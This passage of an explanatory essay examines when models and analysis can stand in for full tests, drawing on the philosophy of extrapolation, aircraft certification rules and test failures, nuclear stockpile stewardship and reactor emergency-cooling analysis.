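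This reply applies only to what the systems share. The physics of water pressure had centuries of evidence behind it, but the arrangement of elements in the tricell walls was particular to one project. Oberkampf and colleagues hold that a simulation deserves much less confidence than an established scientific theory because it also depends on the grid, the computer code and the analyst's skill. They recommend testing at several levels, from simple problems through subsystems to the complete system where possible, so that less of the deduction goes unchecked. Shared rules can also spread mistakes. An American design code had influenced the Norwegian rules on shear, and Collins and colleagues noted that its provisions were still unchanged years after the accident.

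### The extrapolator's circle

To apply old systems' test results to a new system, people must know that the new system resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Finding this out can be as hard as testing the new system. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Suppose experiments on rats show that a substance X causes a disease Y by producing an intermediate chemical Z. To conclude that X also causes Y in humans, researchers check whether the mechanism is the same. But Khosrowi explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) that once they have shown that X produces Z in humans and that Z produces Y in humans, they already know that X causes Y in humans without needing the rat experiments.

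Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism, a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first learn the whole mechanism in an animal. They then compare the animal with humans only at the stages where the two are likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that any effect must pass through. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It causes liver cancer in some animals, such as rats, but species differ widely in how they metabolise it. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, another major cause. If aflatoxin produces the same change at the late stage in humans as in rats, any earlier differences have not blocked its effect, so researchers don't need to trace every step before it. They could examine parts of the process in human cell cultures without exposing anyone to the poison.

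Reiss objects that this still requires a great deal of knowledge. Biological and social mechanisms are often so complicated that researchers struggle to learn them even in the animal or the laboratory, and they must also know where differences are likely. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, after which severe malnutrition among the youngest children fell by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. The children's biology was probably much the same, but families in Bangladesh often substituted the extra food for ordinary meals or gave it to other family members. The programme also taught mothers, although men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household.

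Khosrowi's own criticism is the most relevant to replacing tests. Researchers in the aflatoxin case were explaining what had happened after people ate the poison and some fell ill, but someone who wants to skip a test has to predict what will happen. Before anyone distributes mosquito nets in a region, statistics from that region cannot show whether people will hang them up properly, and handing some out to see would be running the test. Khosrowi suggests studying the pieces separately, for instance by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net, since some might say they would fish with it.

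Even where Steel's method works, it does not give the size of an effect, so researchers have no number to compare with a margin. According to *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009), Steel's theorem lets them infer only that a substance raises the risk of disease in a new population, provided that the mechanism is intact in at least some of its members. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* nevertheless defends mechanistic evidence, using examples from the development of statins. It argues that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are alike.

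Engineers can also build the new system to resemble the tested one. Reiss describes how the US Federal Communications Commission did this with its radio spectrum auctions in the 1990s. The possible rules were too complex for theorists to predict the results, so researchers tried them in laboratory experiments, and the real auctions followed the rules that had worked best. Developers of neural networks are less able to do this because they do not choose the weights. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, sees many of the difficulties in research on large language models as questions about the limits of extrapolation. A researcher who has explained how one network does a task must still check whether the next network does it the same way.

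## When do aviation regulators accept analysis instead of a test?

Since the early 1940s, a rule has governed when airliner manufacturers can count experience with one structure as evidence for another. The rule, now section 25.307 of the US airworthiness code (14 CFR), requires a manufacturer to show that an airframe is strong enough in every critical loading condition, such as a sharp pull-up or a hard landing. The manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise it must run tests. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Proof of Structure* (2014) describes acceptable ways to comply.

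The strength requirements refer to two loads. Limit load is the greatest load the aircraft should meet in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent bending. Ultimate load is normally 1.5 times limit load, and the structure must carry it without breaking. In a 2022 feature on certification, the journalist Keith Button gives the example of wings that must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity in service and therefore 3.75 times in the test rig.

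Most of the evidence comes from analysis, although the rule seems to favour tests. The FAA calls compliance by test alone "impractical in most cases". An airframe has many critical loading conditions, and a test to ultimate load often bends the structure permanently, so engineers can't test every condition on one airframe. They test a few, sometimes combining several so that each section gets its worst load, and compare the results with a computer model. They then use the model to analyse the remaining conditions.

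The FAA accepts standard engineering formulas where forces follow well-defined paths through the structure. It is stricter about finite element models, the kind of analysis that went wrong on Sleipner A. It considers these models reliable for complex structures in modern aircraft "only when validated by full scale tests", on the ground or in flight.

### New, similar and derivative structures

How much testing a manufacturer must do depends mainly on how closely the structure resembles one that someone has already tested. The FAA uses three categories:

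| Category | Resemblance to tested structures | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design or materials, or behaviour that analysis backed by earlier tests does not predict adequately | Analysis and new strength tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Similar or comparable design and materials | Analysis, earlier tests and some additional tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical design, materials and stress levels | Analysis and earlier tests |

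A wing with different spacing between its ribs, the crosswise frames that hold its shape, may need additional tests if engineers have to change the validated model extensively. A heavier version of an existing aircraft may need none if the designers keep the same layout and materials and only thicken some parts and enlarge some fasteners. The manufacturer must justify its choice of category by comparing loads, strains, materials and deflections with those of the tested structure, including how far the new stresses exceed the tested ones. The consequences of a failure also affect how much testing the FAA expects.

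None of this gives a formula for how similar is similar enough. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told Button that "it takes engineering judgment to draw the line". EASA decides case by case, considering both the changes to the aircraft and the agency's experience with the applicant and the software.

When a manufacturer does test, it usually works upwards from small pieces. Engineers first pull, shear and crush small samples of material, then test details such as joints and the edges of access holes. Next come sub-components, such as a wing panel or a section of spar (the main beam of a wing), then whole components, such as a wing or a fin, and finally a nearly complete airframe. Small tests are cheap enough to repeat, so they can show how much the strength of a material or joint varies. Only the large tests show whether the model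 correctly predicts how load is shared among thousands of connected parts.

If a test result disagrees with the analysis, the manufacturer must find out why, even if the structure survived ultimate load, because the manufacturer still relies on that analysis for the conditions it didn't test.

Manufacturers may also comply by testing alone, but the one wing they test may be stronger than the average wing from the factory. If a structure carries flight loads along a single path, with no second path to take over when a part breaks, the test loads must be higher to allow for variation in the material. For metals, the manufacturer can multiply the loads by 1.15, which raises the ultimate test load from 1.5 to 1.725 times limit load. In American military practice, engineers may skip the static test for certain minor parts with highly predictable loads if they design those parts for 1.875 times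 limit load, which is 25% more than usual.

### An antenna on the roof

Airlines that offer satellite internet carry an antenna on top of the fuselage under a streamlined housing called a radome. A representative radome is about 3 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and 33 centimetres high. Air that breaks away from the surface behind it could shake the aircraft. Vibration rule 25.251(b) requires a flight demonstration that no part of the aircraft vibrates excessively at any speed up to its dive speed, which is well above cruising speed. The aircraft has already passed without the antenna, so the manufacturer would like to avoid repeating the whole demonstration. According to Bekemeyer and colleagues, manufacturers have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200 and Boeing 737-8.

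The manufacturer uses simulation to try to prove only that the radome doesn't change the result of the original flight demonstration, not that the whole aircraft is free of vibration. Both the FAA and EASA accept flow simulation as evidence for this narrower claim.

It then has to choose suitable equations. For this requirement, EASA has called for "a full Navier-Stokes code with robust turbulence modelling". The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, including viscosity, the internal friction that slows air near a surface and can make the flow separate from it. A simpler method that ignores viscosity might predict smooth flow over the radome when the real flow would separate.

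Next, engineers divide the air around the aircraft into millions of small cells and calculate the high-speed flow through them. They look for shock waves, separated flow and anything else unsteady enough to cause vibration. If they find none, the original demonstration still counts, and the regulator records an "equivalent level of safety" finding because the manufacturer has met the purpose of the rule another way. If they do find something, the manufacturer has to reshape the radome or test the aircraft in flight.

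This case meets the conditions for relying on an explanation better than most. The change is small, and the original aircraft has years of flight data. The manufacturer also only needs to show that the flow stays smooth, and the usual simplified form of the Navier-Stokes equations, which averages out the turbulence, predicts smooth flow well. It predicts badly separated flow poorly, but the manufacturer doesn't need to calculate how violently the aircraft would shake if the flow separated.

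Still, analysis replaces only some tests. Rob Gregg, chief aerodynamicist of Boeing's airliner division, told Button that the FAA accepts analysis for minor changes, such as an antenna already approved on a derivative of the same aircraft, and that this typically reduces the number of flight tests. The flow simulation also leaves out bird strikes, which usually determine how strong the radome must be. Bekemeyer and colleagues write that simulating such rare events may be impossible or too expensive, so real projects might cover them with physical tests.

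The same simplified equations are much less useful for predicting a stall, when air separates from the wing and lift collapses. Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford University, told Button that the equations' figure for a wing's maximum lift can differ by 10 to 15% from that of a more detailed and accurate simulation. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an error of that size changes the predicted stalling speed by about 5 to 8%. For an aircraft that stalls at 110 knots, the error is roughly 5 to 9 knots, which is a lot for a pilot taking off from a short runway.

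Simulation can still make such tests safer, because a model too inaccurate to certify a take-off speed may be accurate enough to alert a test crew to a problem. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled just after take-off during a certification test in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. Gulfstream was aiming for a low take-off speed so that the jet could use short runways. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the company could have recognised that the target was unachievable if it had checked its speeds with a simulation or a physics-based analysis.

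### Certification by analysis in 2026

Engineers call the wider effort to replace flight and ground tests with models "certification by analysis". It could save a lot of time, since a manufacturer typically spends 12 to 18 months flying the manoeuvres needed to certify a new airliner. Gregg expected that models could eventually replace half of the conditions flown. Models could also cover combinations of failures that would be too dangerous to test with a crew on board.

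The published guidance mostly describes how to present a case for analysis. *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, 2021) recommends that applicants control the versions of their models, verify the models, check that people applied them correctly, validate them, justify their adequacy given possible errors, and assess whether they apply to the requirement. The institute doesn't endorse a method for any requirement and leaves that decision to the applicant and the regulator.

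SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft, Products* (2025) is mainly for advanced air mobility, which includes electric air taxis. It does not cover structural design and modelling, so it does not apply to analysis of a wing's strength.

The largest gap is in estimating how wrong a model might be, known as uncertainty quantification. In July 2025, Bekemeyer and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Boeing, Airbus and NASA set other engineers a challenge problem to improve its methods. They write that it is crucial to certification by analysis but "not as far developed as necessary".

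Participants add a radome to a standard research design for an airliner. They calculate the air pressure on it in conditions that include Mach 0.96 and flight with the nose pointing as much as five degrees to one side. From the pressure they work out the load on each of the nine joints between the radome and the fuselage, and then each joint's reserve factor, which is its strength divided by its load. A joint passes if its reserve factor is at least 1, but participants must also estimate the total uncertainty. Their results are due in January 2027.

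The organisers list 21 sources of uncertainty. One arises when engineers measure a model's error for air flowing over a simple bump in a wind tunnel and then assume the same error for a bump on an aircraft. Extrapolating the error estimate in this way raises the same problem as extrapolating the prediction. They also leave open how much confidence regulators should demand, because that needs much more discussion with the authorities.

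Regulators could easily demand too much of simulations. Alonso said that he would want a simulation to show with at least 99.9999% certainty that an aircraft meets a safety threshold. By the 3/p rule, showing this through testing would take about 3 million trials without a failure, far more than anyone flies for a certification manoeuvre. He also said that simulations need only be as good as flight tests, which is a far lower standard. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the existing process contains many unquantified uncertainties. But it has produced safe aircraft for decades, and a new process based on simulation would start without such a record.

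### How well models predict the breaking load

Full-scale strength tests are a good check on analysis because engineers predict the result before loading the structure. In February 2006, Airbus was bending the wings of an A380 test airframe in Toulouse towards 1.5 times limit load. The wing broke between the inboard and outboard engines when it had deflected by 7.4 metres. FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target* puts the failure between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load.

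Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, said that the result was within 3% of the target and showed how accurate the finite element model was. He had a point, since the errors on Sleipner A were far larger. But Airbus had been saving weight, and its model predicted no margin at ultimate load, so an error of 3% was enough to make the wing fail. With a margin of 5%, the same model would have been accurate enough. Without the test, Airbus would have delivered wings slightly weaker than the rule requires.

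Airbus then used analysis to avoid a second test. Garcia said the company would use the test result to calibrate its model, then use the model to prove the production wings were strong enough. He expected them to need "essentially no modifications", but Airbus did end up strengthening them. Max Kingsley-Jones of Flight International reported that the company was fitting an interim reinforcement while it redesigned the parts. According to Airbus, he wrote, EASA had reviewed its analysis and approved its approach. The reinforcement strips and their bolts weighed only 30 kilograms, according to a magazine report reposted on a forum in *A380 modification because of the test results*.

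According to Flight International, Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, told reporters that the static test "will not be redone". A contributor to a system-safety mailing list later confirmed, in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, that the aircraft was certified without repeating the destructive test. This was consistent with FAA guidance, which makes the need for more testing after an early failure depend on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis. The strengthened wing differed only slightly from the one Airbus had just broken, so the model had to extrapolate very little.

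Boeing's models of the 787, whose wings and fuselage are largely carbon fibre, missed a way for the joint between them to fail, which was a worse error than Airbus's slight overestimate of its wing's strength. During static tests, layers of fibre separated where the wings meet the body, at loads well below the 150% target. Aerospace Testing International reports that the models had not predicted the problem and that the joint was not transferring forces as its designers intended.

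Other tests go as planned. Lockheed Martin finished static testing of the F-35A fighter to 150% of limit load with "zero structural failures", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This result shows that the airframe was strong enough, but not that the model was accurate, because a structure that survives may be much stronger than predicted and heavier than necessary. Boggs (1979), in *The History of Static Test and Air Force Structures Testing*, wrote that test engineers regard a programme with no failures as suspect.

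Individual cases can't show how often analysis is wrong, because failures attract more attention than passes. One set of records, now decades old, covers ten years of major strength tests on 24 wing systems and ten fuselages. A third of the wing systems were seriously understrength as first designed. If those 24 were typical, the true proportion was probably between 18% and 53%. Engineers brought most of the weak aircraft up to standard by strengthening them locally, so the tests also identified the few places that needed more metal. These results come from older methods of analysis, so they don't give an error rate for current ones.

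Engineers commonly make the mistake of thinking that the factor of 1.5 makes such errors harmless, according to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. The factor allows for loads above the limit, for extra bending under those loads, and for parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. If an error in the analysis uses up part of it, the aircraft has less strength left for a violent storm.

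A single full-scale test is good at revealing errors in the model. Acar, Kale and Haftka calculated how much certification tests reduce the probability of structural failure, and found that they help most when safety factors are low and most of the uncertainty is systematic. Breaking one wing will show whether a model overestimates the strength of every wing by 10%, but it will almost certainly miss a serious flaw that affects only one wing in a thousand.

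### The B-47 and the wrong test

The US Air Force accepted the B-47, a jet bomber, after a static test in 1950, and had more than 1,200 in service by 1957. On 13 March 1958 two broke up in flight, one over Florida and one over Oklahoma, after 2,077 and 2,418 hours of flying. Three more were lost within about a month. The Air Force attributed one of those losses to overload and believed that the other two bombers, like the first pair, had failed from fatigue.

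Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, even when each load is far too small to break a sound structure. A static test applies a few very large loads, so a wing can pass it and still crack after two thousand hours of ordinary flying. Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, writes that the B-47's engineers assumed that overload was the only threat to its structure. According to many textbooks of the time, a designer's work was finished once the aircraft had enough static strength. This belief had seemed reasonable because earlier aircraft rarely flew long enough to develop fatigue cracks and were made of more forgiving materials.

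The bomber's use had also changed. According to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, its designers had intended it to fly at high altitude, but in late 1957 crews began flying it extensively at low level, where the air is rougher, and practising a steep pull-up for releasing nuclear weapons. Its gross weight also grew, from 125,000 pounds in the first model to 206,700 in a later one.

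The static test had correctly measured strength, but nobody had considered fatigue. People who choose tests can overlook an important process, just as the strut's designer overlooked buckling. A test covers an overlooked process only if that process occurs under the test conditions, and fatigue takes thousands of repeated loads.

The Air Force responded with more testing and better theory. Boeing, Douglas and a government laboratory each put a B-47 through repeated loads. The Boeing airframe failed after 1,275 test hours at a place in the fuselage nobody had expected, and the Douglas one later failed in the same place. The three laboratories were supposed to apply identical loads, but Lincoln notes that their results differed significantly. Under the rules that followed, the Air Force calculated an airframe's safe life by dividing the hours it lasted in a fatigue test, usually by four. With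 a factor of four, a fighter meant to fly for 4,000 hours had to survive 16,000 hours in the laboratory.

Even a fatigue test could give misleading results when its loads were unrealistic. A KC-135 tanker's wing lasted 55,000 simulated hours, and the Air Force used that result to estimate a safe life of about 13,000 hours. The National Academies' *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997) reports that wings in service began cracking earlier than expected, and that the Air Force ran a second, more realistic test in 1972.

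A fatigue test can also miss a flaw that the tested part doesn't have. The F-111 fighter-bomber's wing structure reached 16,000 test hours after several failures and repairs, and the Air Force accepted the aircraft for service. In December 1969, an F-111 lost a wing after about 100 flight hours. Investigators found a manufacturing flaw in a steel fitting, which the factory's inspections had missed because of its position and angle. The fitting used in the fatigue test didn't have that flaw.

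The Air Force's solution combined a test of every aircraft with an understanding of how steel breaks. Steel is more brittle when cold, so a crack it could tolerate on a warm day may break it at −40 °C. Engineers cooled each F-111 to that temperature and loaded it to its design limit. If it survived, they knew it had no crack above a certain size, and could calculate how many hours a smaller one would take to become dangerous at normal temperatures. By February 1972 they had tested 340 aircraft this way, and they repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours. Lincoln counts 11 major failures in these tests over the following decades. Each of those aircraft would have failed in service sooner than the earlier fatigue tests had implied.

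## How are nuclear weapons and reactors assured without full tests?

Aircraft manufacturers can break a wing to check their calculations, but nuclear engineers have no equivalent test. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, just before a testing moratorium, and engineers would not break the main cooling pipe of a working power station to test its emergency pumps. In both fields, they test parts, run experiments that stop short of the real event, and use computer models to predict from the results how the complete system would behave.

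### Stockpile stewardship

In 1993 Congress and the president ordered a programme, now called stockpile stewardship, to maintain the weapons without exploding any. Much of the work is ordinary testing. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a modern weapon has about 6,000 components, and a test ban restricts testing only of those in the nuclear subsystem. Engineers can test the others as often as they like.

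Inspectors also withdraw warheads from service, X-ray some and take others apart. Brookings counts more than 13,800 weapons inspected since 1958. These inspections produced about 800 findings, roughly half of which required a change to the weapon, its manufacture or its official rating. But the samples are small. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories take about 13 weapons of each type, remove the nuclear part, and drop, burn and spin the rest. If none of the 13 has a particular defect, the engineers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 21% of that type have it. Ten such rounds without finding the defect would lower the figure to about 2%, but only if the defect was present throughout, and defects caused by ageing may appear between rounds.

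Physicists study the nuclear part with experiments that never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. At one Los Alamos facility, they take X-ray pictures of an imploding mock-up that contains another material instead of plutonium, then compare the pictures with a simulation. At Livermore, the lasers of the National Ignition Facility briefly create conditions similar to those in a nuclear explosion.

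The simulations combine physical laws, measured properties of materials and data from more than 1,000 past explosions. Where physicists don't understand a process well enough to calculate it, they use an adjustable number set to match past tests. Miller (2025), a former director of Livermore, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that designers once needed different settings for different tests of the same family of weapons. One set can now often reproduce the tests of a whole category, which is much better evidence that the physics is right, though no single approach yet reproduces the entire record. Miller also recalls that from the 1960s, calculations of past tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Physicists solved this problem only after testing had ended, so for decades designers relied on simulations they knew were wrong in some way.

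Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia state whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether a full test is needed to find out. A separate team, which includes retired weapon designers, advises the military commander responsible for the weapons. The energy and defence secretaries then report to the president. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* accepts that outsiders can examine the laboratories' methods but not repeat their analysis, because most of the people with the necessary expertise work in the weapons programme. It therefore calls for the laboratories to check one another's work more often.

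### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised much of this evidence using quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. The National Academies' *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 2008 review requested by Congress, describes the method. Engineers list the critical steps in a weapon's operation. For each step they estimate the minimum performance needed, the performance they expect, and how far each estimate could be wrong. They divide the margin (M), the gap between expected and minimum performance, by the uncertainty (U), which in simple cases is the sum of the two possible errors. If the result is well above 1, they can be confident in that step.

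Suppose a pump must deliver at least 40 litres a second, give or take 3, and engineers expect it to deliver 60, give or take 5. The margin is 20, the uncertainty is 8, and their ratio is 2.5. If wear reduces the flow by 1 litre a second each year, and the uncertainty grows by half a litre a second each year, then after eight years the margin and uncertainty are both 12 and the ratio has fallen to 1. The engineers can raise it again by repairing the pump or measuring its wear more accurately.

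As with the steel strut, the risk depends on whether U is a firm limit or a typical error. If U is one standard deviation of a bell curve, a ratio of 2.5 implies about a 0.6% chance of falling short. If U is two standard deviations, the chance is about one in 3.5 million. The 2008 reviewers found that the laboratories had no common definition of U.

The reviewers judged the method "sound and valuable" but its use incomplete. In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories had explicitly applied it to only one performance measure per warhead. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* says that the laboratories spent much of their effort varying the inputs to their simulations to see how the outputs changed. This cannot reveal a process that the simulation leaves out, and the reviewers noted that some processes already recognised as potentially important were missing. They also wrote that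 it is unclear how to estimate a simulation's error for an experiment nobody has done, so the estimate has to rely on expert judgment.

The reviewers gave an example of how one percentage can describe two different risks. Suppose one device in ten fails because of variation in manufacturing. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. Now suppose the devices are practically identical, but physicists are unsure of some property of the material, which creates a 10% chance that every device fails. A second device then doesn't improve the chance of success. Ignorance about physics is usually of this second kind, since a mistaken theory applies to the whole stockpile.

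The reviewers wanted new designs to have margins at least three times the uncertainties and to be close to designs that had already been exploded, preferably lying between two of them. But the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* acknowledges that the laboratories have no accepted way to measure how close two designs are. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty when they decide whether a new wing is similar enough to a tested one.

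### Ageing plutonium

Radioactive decay slowly damages a weapon's plutonium core, called a pit. The United States stopped making pits in quantity in 1989, so nearly all of its pits are at least 37 years old. GAO (2024), the audit office of Congress, notes that they are now older than any pits evaluated in the underground tests. The old test data no longer cover the weapons' present condition, even though the designs have not changed.

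In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains the weapons. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the work and put the minimum for most types above 100 years. Congress sought an update in 2019. JASON's reply, which NNSA (2020) sent to the Senate, reported no impending problem but warned that the simulations "could be out of their domain of validity" for aged pits. It gave no new lifetimes, which an official attributed to a lack of data, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal*. JASON complained that the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority.

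The latest assessment is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), completed in March. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as the stockpile's found no deterioration that mattered to performance. Later measurements found gradual changes. JASON concluded that they "do not call into question present weapons performance", but that reliable predictions need further experiments, computation and theory. The laboratories expect to update their estimates for each weapon by 2030. A facility for X-raying plutonium in subcritical experiments is behind schedule, and JASON wants those experiments done by 2035. It also called some statistical analyses of old data "difficult, and risky", because the people who collected the data had not designed the measurements to isolate ageing.

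The NNSA released only a summary, in August 2026. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) notes that the summary's conclusions may complicate the case for making large numbers of new pits. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) goes further and argues that the government is compromising safety to fix a problem that doesn't exist. JASON was more cautious. It found no present problem but still recommended building the capacity to make pits in case a problem appears.

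### Cooling a reactor that has lost its water

A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. If a main pipe breaks, the cooling water flashes to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but in the first seconds radioactive decay still produces about 6% of full power, or 180 megawatts. Emergency pumps have to flood the core before the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, overheats.

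A US regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, has set the requirements since 1974. The calculated temperature of the hottest cladding must not exceed 1,204 °C (2,200 °F), because steam reacts rapidly with the metal at such temperatures, releasing heat and hydrogen and making the metal brittle. Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and hydrogen production must stay below 1% of the theoretical maximum. The core must stay in a shape that water can cool, and the operator must be able to keep cooling it for as long as necessary.

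At first, companies had to show this with deliberately pessimistic models. An appendix to the regulation required them to assume 20% more decay heat than the standard figure, a reactor running at 102% of its licensed power, and the single equipment failure that would do the most harm. This calculation can show that a reactor passes without anyone knowing exactly how hot the core would get. But it doesn't measure the real margin, and an assumption that is pessimistic for one kind of accident may be optimistic for another.

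Since 1988 companies have also been able to use realistic, or "best-estimate", models if they account for the uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits. The regulator accepts 95% as high enough. Engineers commonly run the model 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs, such as decay heat or the flow through the break, at random from their plausible ranges. By the 3/p rule, with p = 5%, they can have 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results would be no higher than the highest temperature from the 59 runs. If that temperature is below 1,204 °C, the reactor passes the temperature criterion.

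The 59 runs account for uncertainty in the inputs, but any mistake in the equations affects all of them, so engineers must also compare the model with experiments. If someone later finds an error in a model, the company must estimate its effect and report the error within 30 days if it changes the peak temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C).

### Small reactors and large ones

Early experiments gave good reason for caution. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho simulated a pipe break in a small, electrically heated apparatus called Semiscale. Most of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The result contributed to a long public hearing on emergency cooling, where the two sides disputed whether results from such a small apparatus applied to a power station.

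The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) came closer to a full test. It was a working 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho with about a sixtieth of the volume of a large commercial one. In December 1978 its operators simulated a break in a main pipe with the nuclear core in place. The cladding peaked at 516 °C, far below the limit, although the reactor was running at only about half power. Water also rewetted the core within seconds, which the engineers had not predicted. This was favourable, but they then had to find out whether the thermometers attached to the outside of the fuel rods had helped to cool the rods.

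Three months later, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania started with a valve that stuck open rather than a broken main pipe. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and throttled the pumps. About half the core melted. The analysis of large breaks had not been wrong, but it was little help in predicting the effects of a slow leak with confused operators. LOFT's programme turned to small breaks soon afterwards.

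No small facility can behave like a large reactor in every respect, because correcting one distortion makes another worse. Japanese engineers built a facility called LSTF at a reactor's full height, so that gravity would drive the water in the same way, but with a forty-eighth of its cross-section. This scaling shrinks widths by a factor of about seven (the square root of 48), so each litre of water touches about seven times as much wall, and the walls give up relatively more heat to the water and cause more friction. If engineers shrink the height as well, water takes less time to fall but steam bubbles stay the same size.

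Engineers deal with this by building several facilities with different distortions and requiring one model to predict the results from all of them. To answer the question Semiscale had raised, they eventually built a full-sized reactor vessel, without nuclear fuel, at Mannheim in Germany. In a small vessel, rising steam tends to block the falling water all the way round the core. In the Mannheim vessel, steam escaped on the side near the break while water fell on the other side, so more water got through than the small experiments had suggested. The small experiments alone could not have established that they were pessimistic in this case.

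### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

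The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and treated lithium-7 as practically inert. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 as well, which produced extra fusion fuel.

The error was 9 megatons, four and a half times the 2 megatons of uncertainty the designers had allowed. Varying every input in their calculation would not have revealed it, because the calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction. A laboratory measurement of how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons might have revealed it, but someone would first have had to suspect lithium-7, just as someone at Sleipner would have had to suspect the tricells.

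Castle Bravo was a new kind of weapon, and its designers had few comparable explosions to check their calculations against. Weapons in today's stockpile are close to tested designs, so if the calculations had left out a reaction with that large an effect, the old test data would have shown it. Castle Bravo is therefore stronger evidence against certifying an unfamiliar design by calculation alone than against certifying the current stockpile without new full tests.

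### What is lost without full tests

In September 2025, the defence analyst Mark Schneider argued for new nuclear test explosions. Miller quotes his objection that "virtually nothing is put into service without testing the finished product". Schneider compares stewardship to putting aircraft into service without flying them.

Earlier critics made more specific arguments, many of them collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008). One is that fitting a model to past explosions is easier than predicting the next one. The history of the National Ignition Facility supports this. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) records a goal of achieving fusion ignition there within two years, but the laboratory did not achieve it until December 2022. The comparison with warheads is imperfect, partly because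 the designers of the laser experiment had no archive of past successes. Still, they had some of the best simulations in the world, and their forecast was wrong by about a decade.

Critics also worry that small changes from repeated refurbishment add up, and that people who have conducted explosive tests are retiring without successors. The National Research Council replied that replacing aged parts removes the effects of ageing, and that engineers deliberately change the nuclear part only once every few decades. But it also said that inspections in recent years had not supplied the data that future assessments would need. Lost skills have also caused trouble. When the laboratories needed a warhead material that factories had last made in the 1990s, recertifying the production process took substantial effort.

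The main reply to Schneider is that full tests never provided statistical confidence. Robert Peurifoy, a former Sandia vice-president, estimated that the eight or so types of weapon then in the stockpile had perhaps 100 successful explosions between them, or about a dozen each. Twelve successes and no failures give 95% confidence only that a type works at least 78% of the time. Showing 90% reliability with the same confidence would take 29 successes without a failure, and showing 99% would take 299. Miller adds that designers almost never tested a weapon as the military meant to use it, and that a test showed the overall yield but little about what had happened inside the weapon.

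The old programme did not test much for ageing either. Brookings reports that only 12 of the 408 tests since 1970 concerned defects in deployed weapons. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded one stockpile weapon a year, and according to the National Academy of Sciences, all but two were newly made.

This answers the argument about reliability better than the argument about surprises. A dozen explosions are too few to estimate a failure rate well, but a single one can expose an error in the model, as Castle Bravo did. Critics are right that stewardship has no experiment in which all the parts of a weapon act together, which could reveal a process nobody had accounted for.

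The question became practical in autumn 2025, when President Trump ordered the start of nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) observed in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile tests. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* expected other countries to follow any American explosion with tests of their own and use them to catch up in nuclear knowledge. Miller reports that the laboratories think a test would do little to reduce an already minimal risk. For a weapon type with twelve successful tests, a thirteenth success would raise the demonstrated reliability from 78% to 79%. Designers could learn more about ageing by exploding a weapon with an old pit, especially if they recorded their prediction beforehand.

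## When can a proof replace the testing of software?

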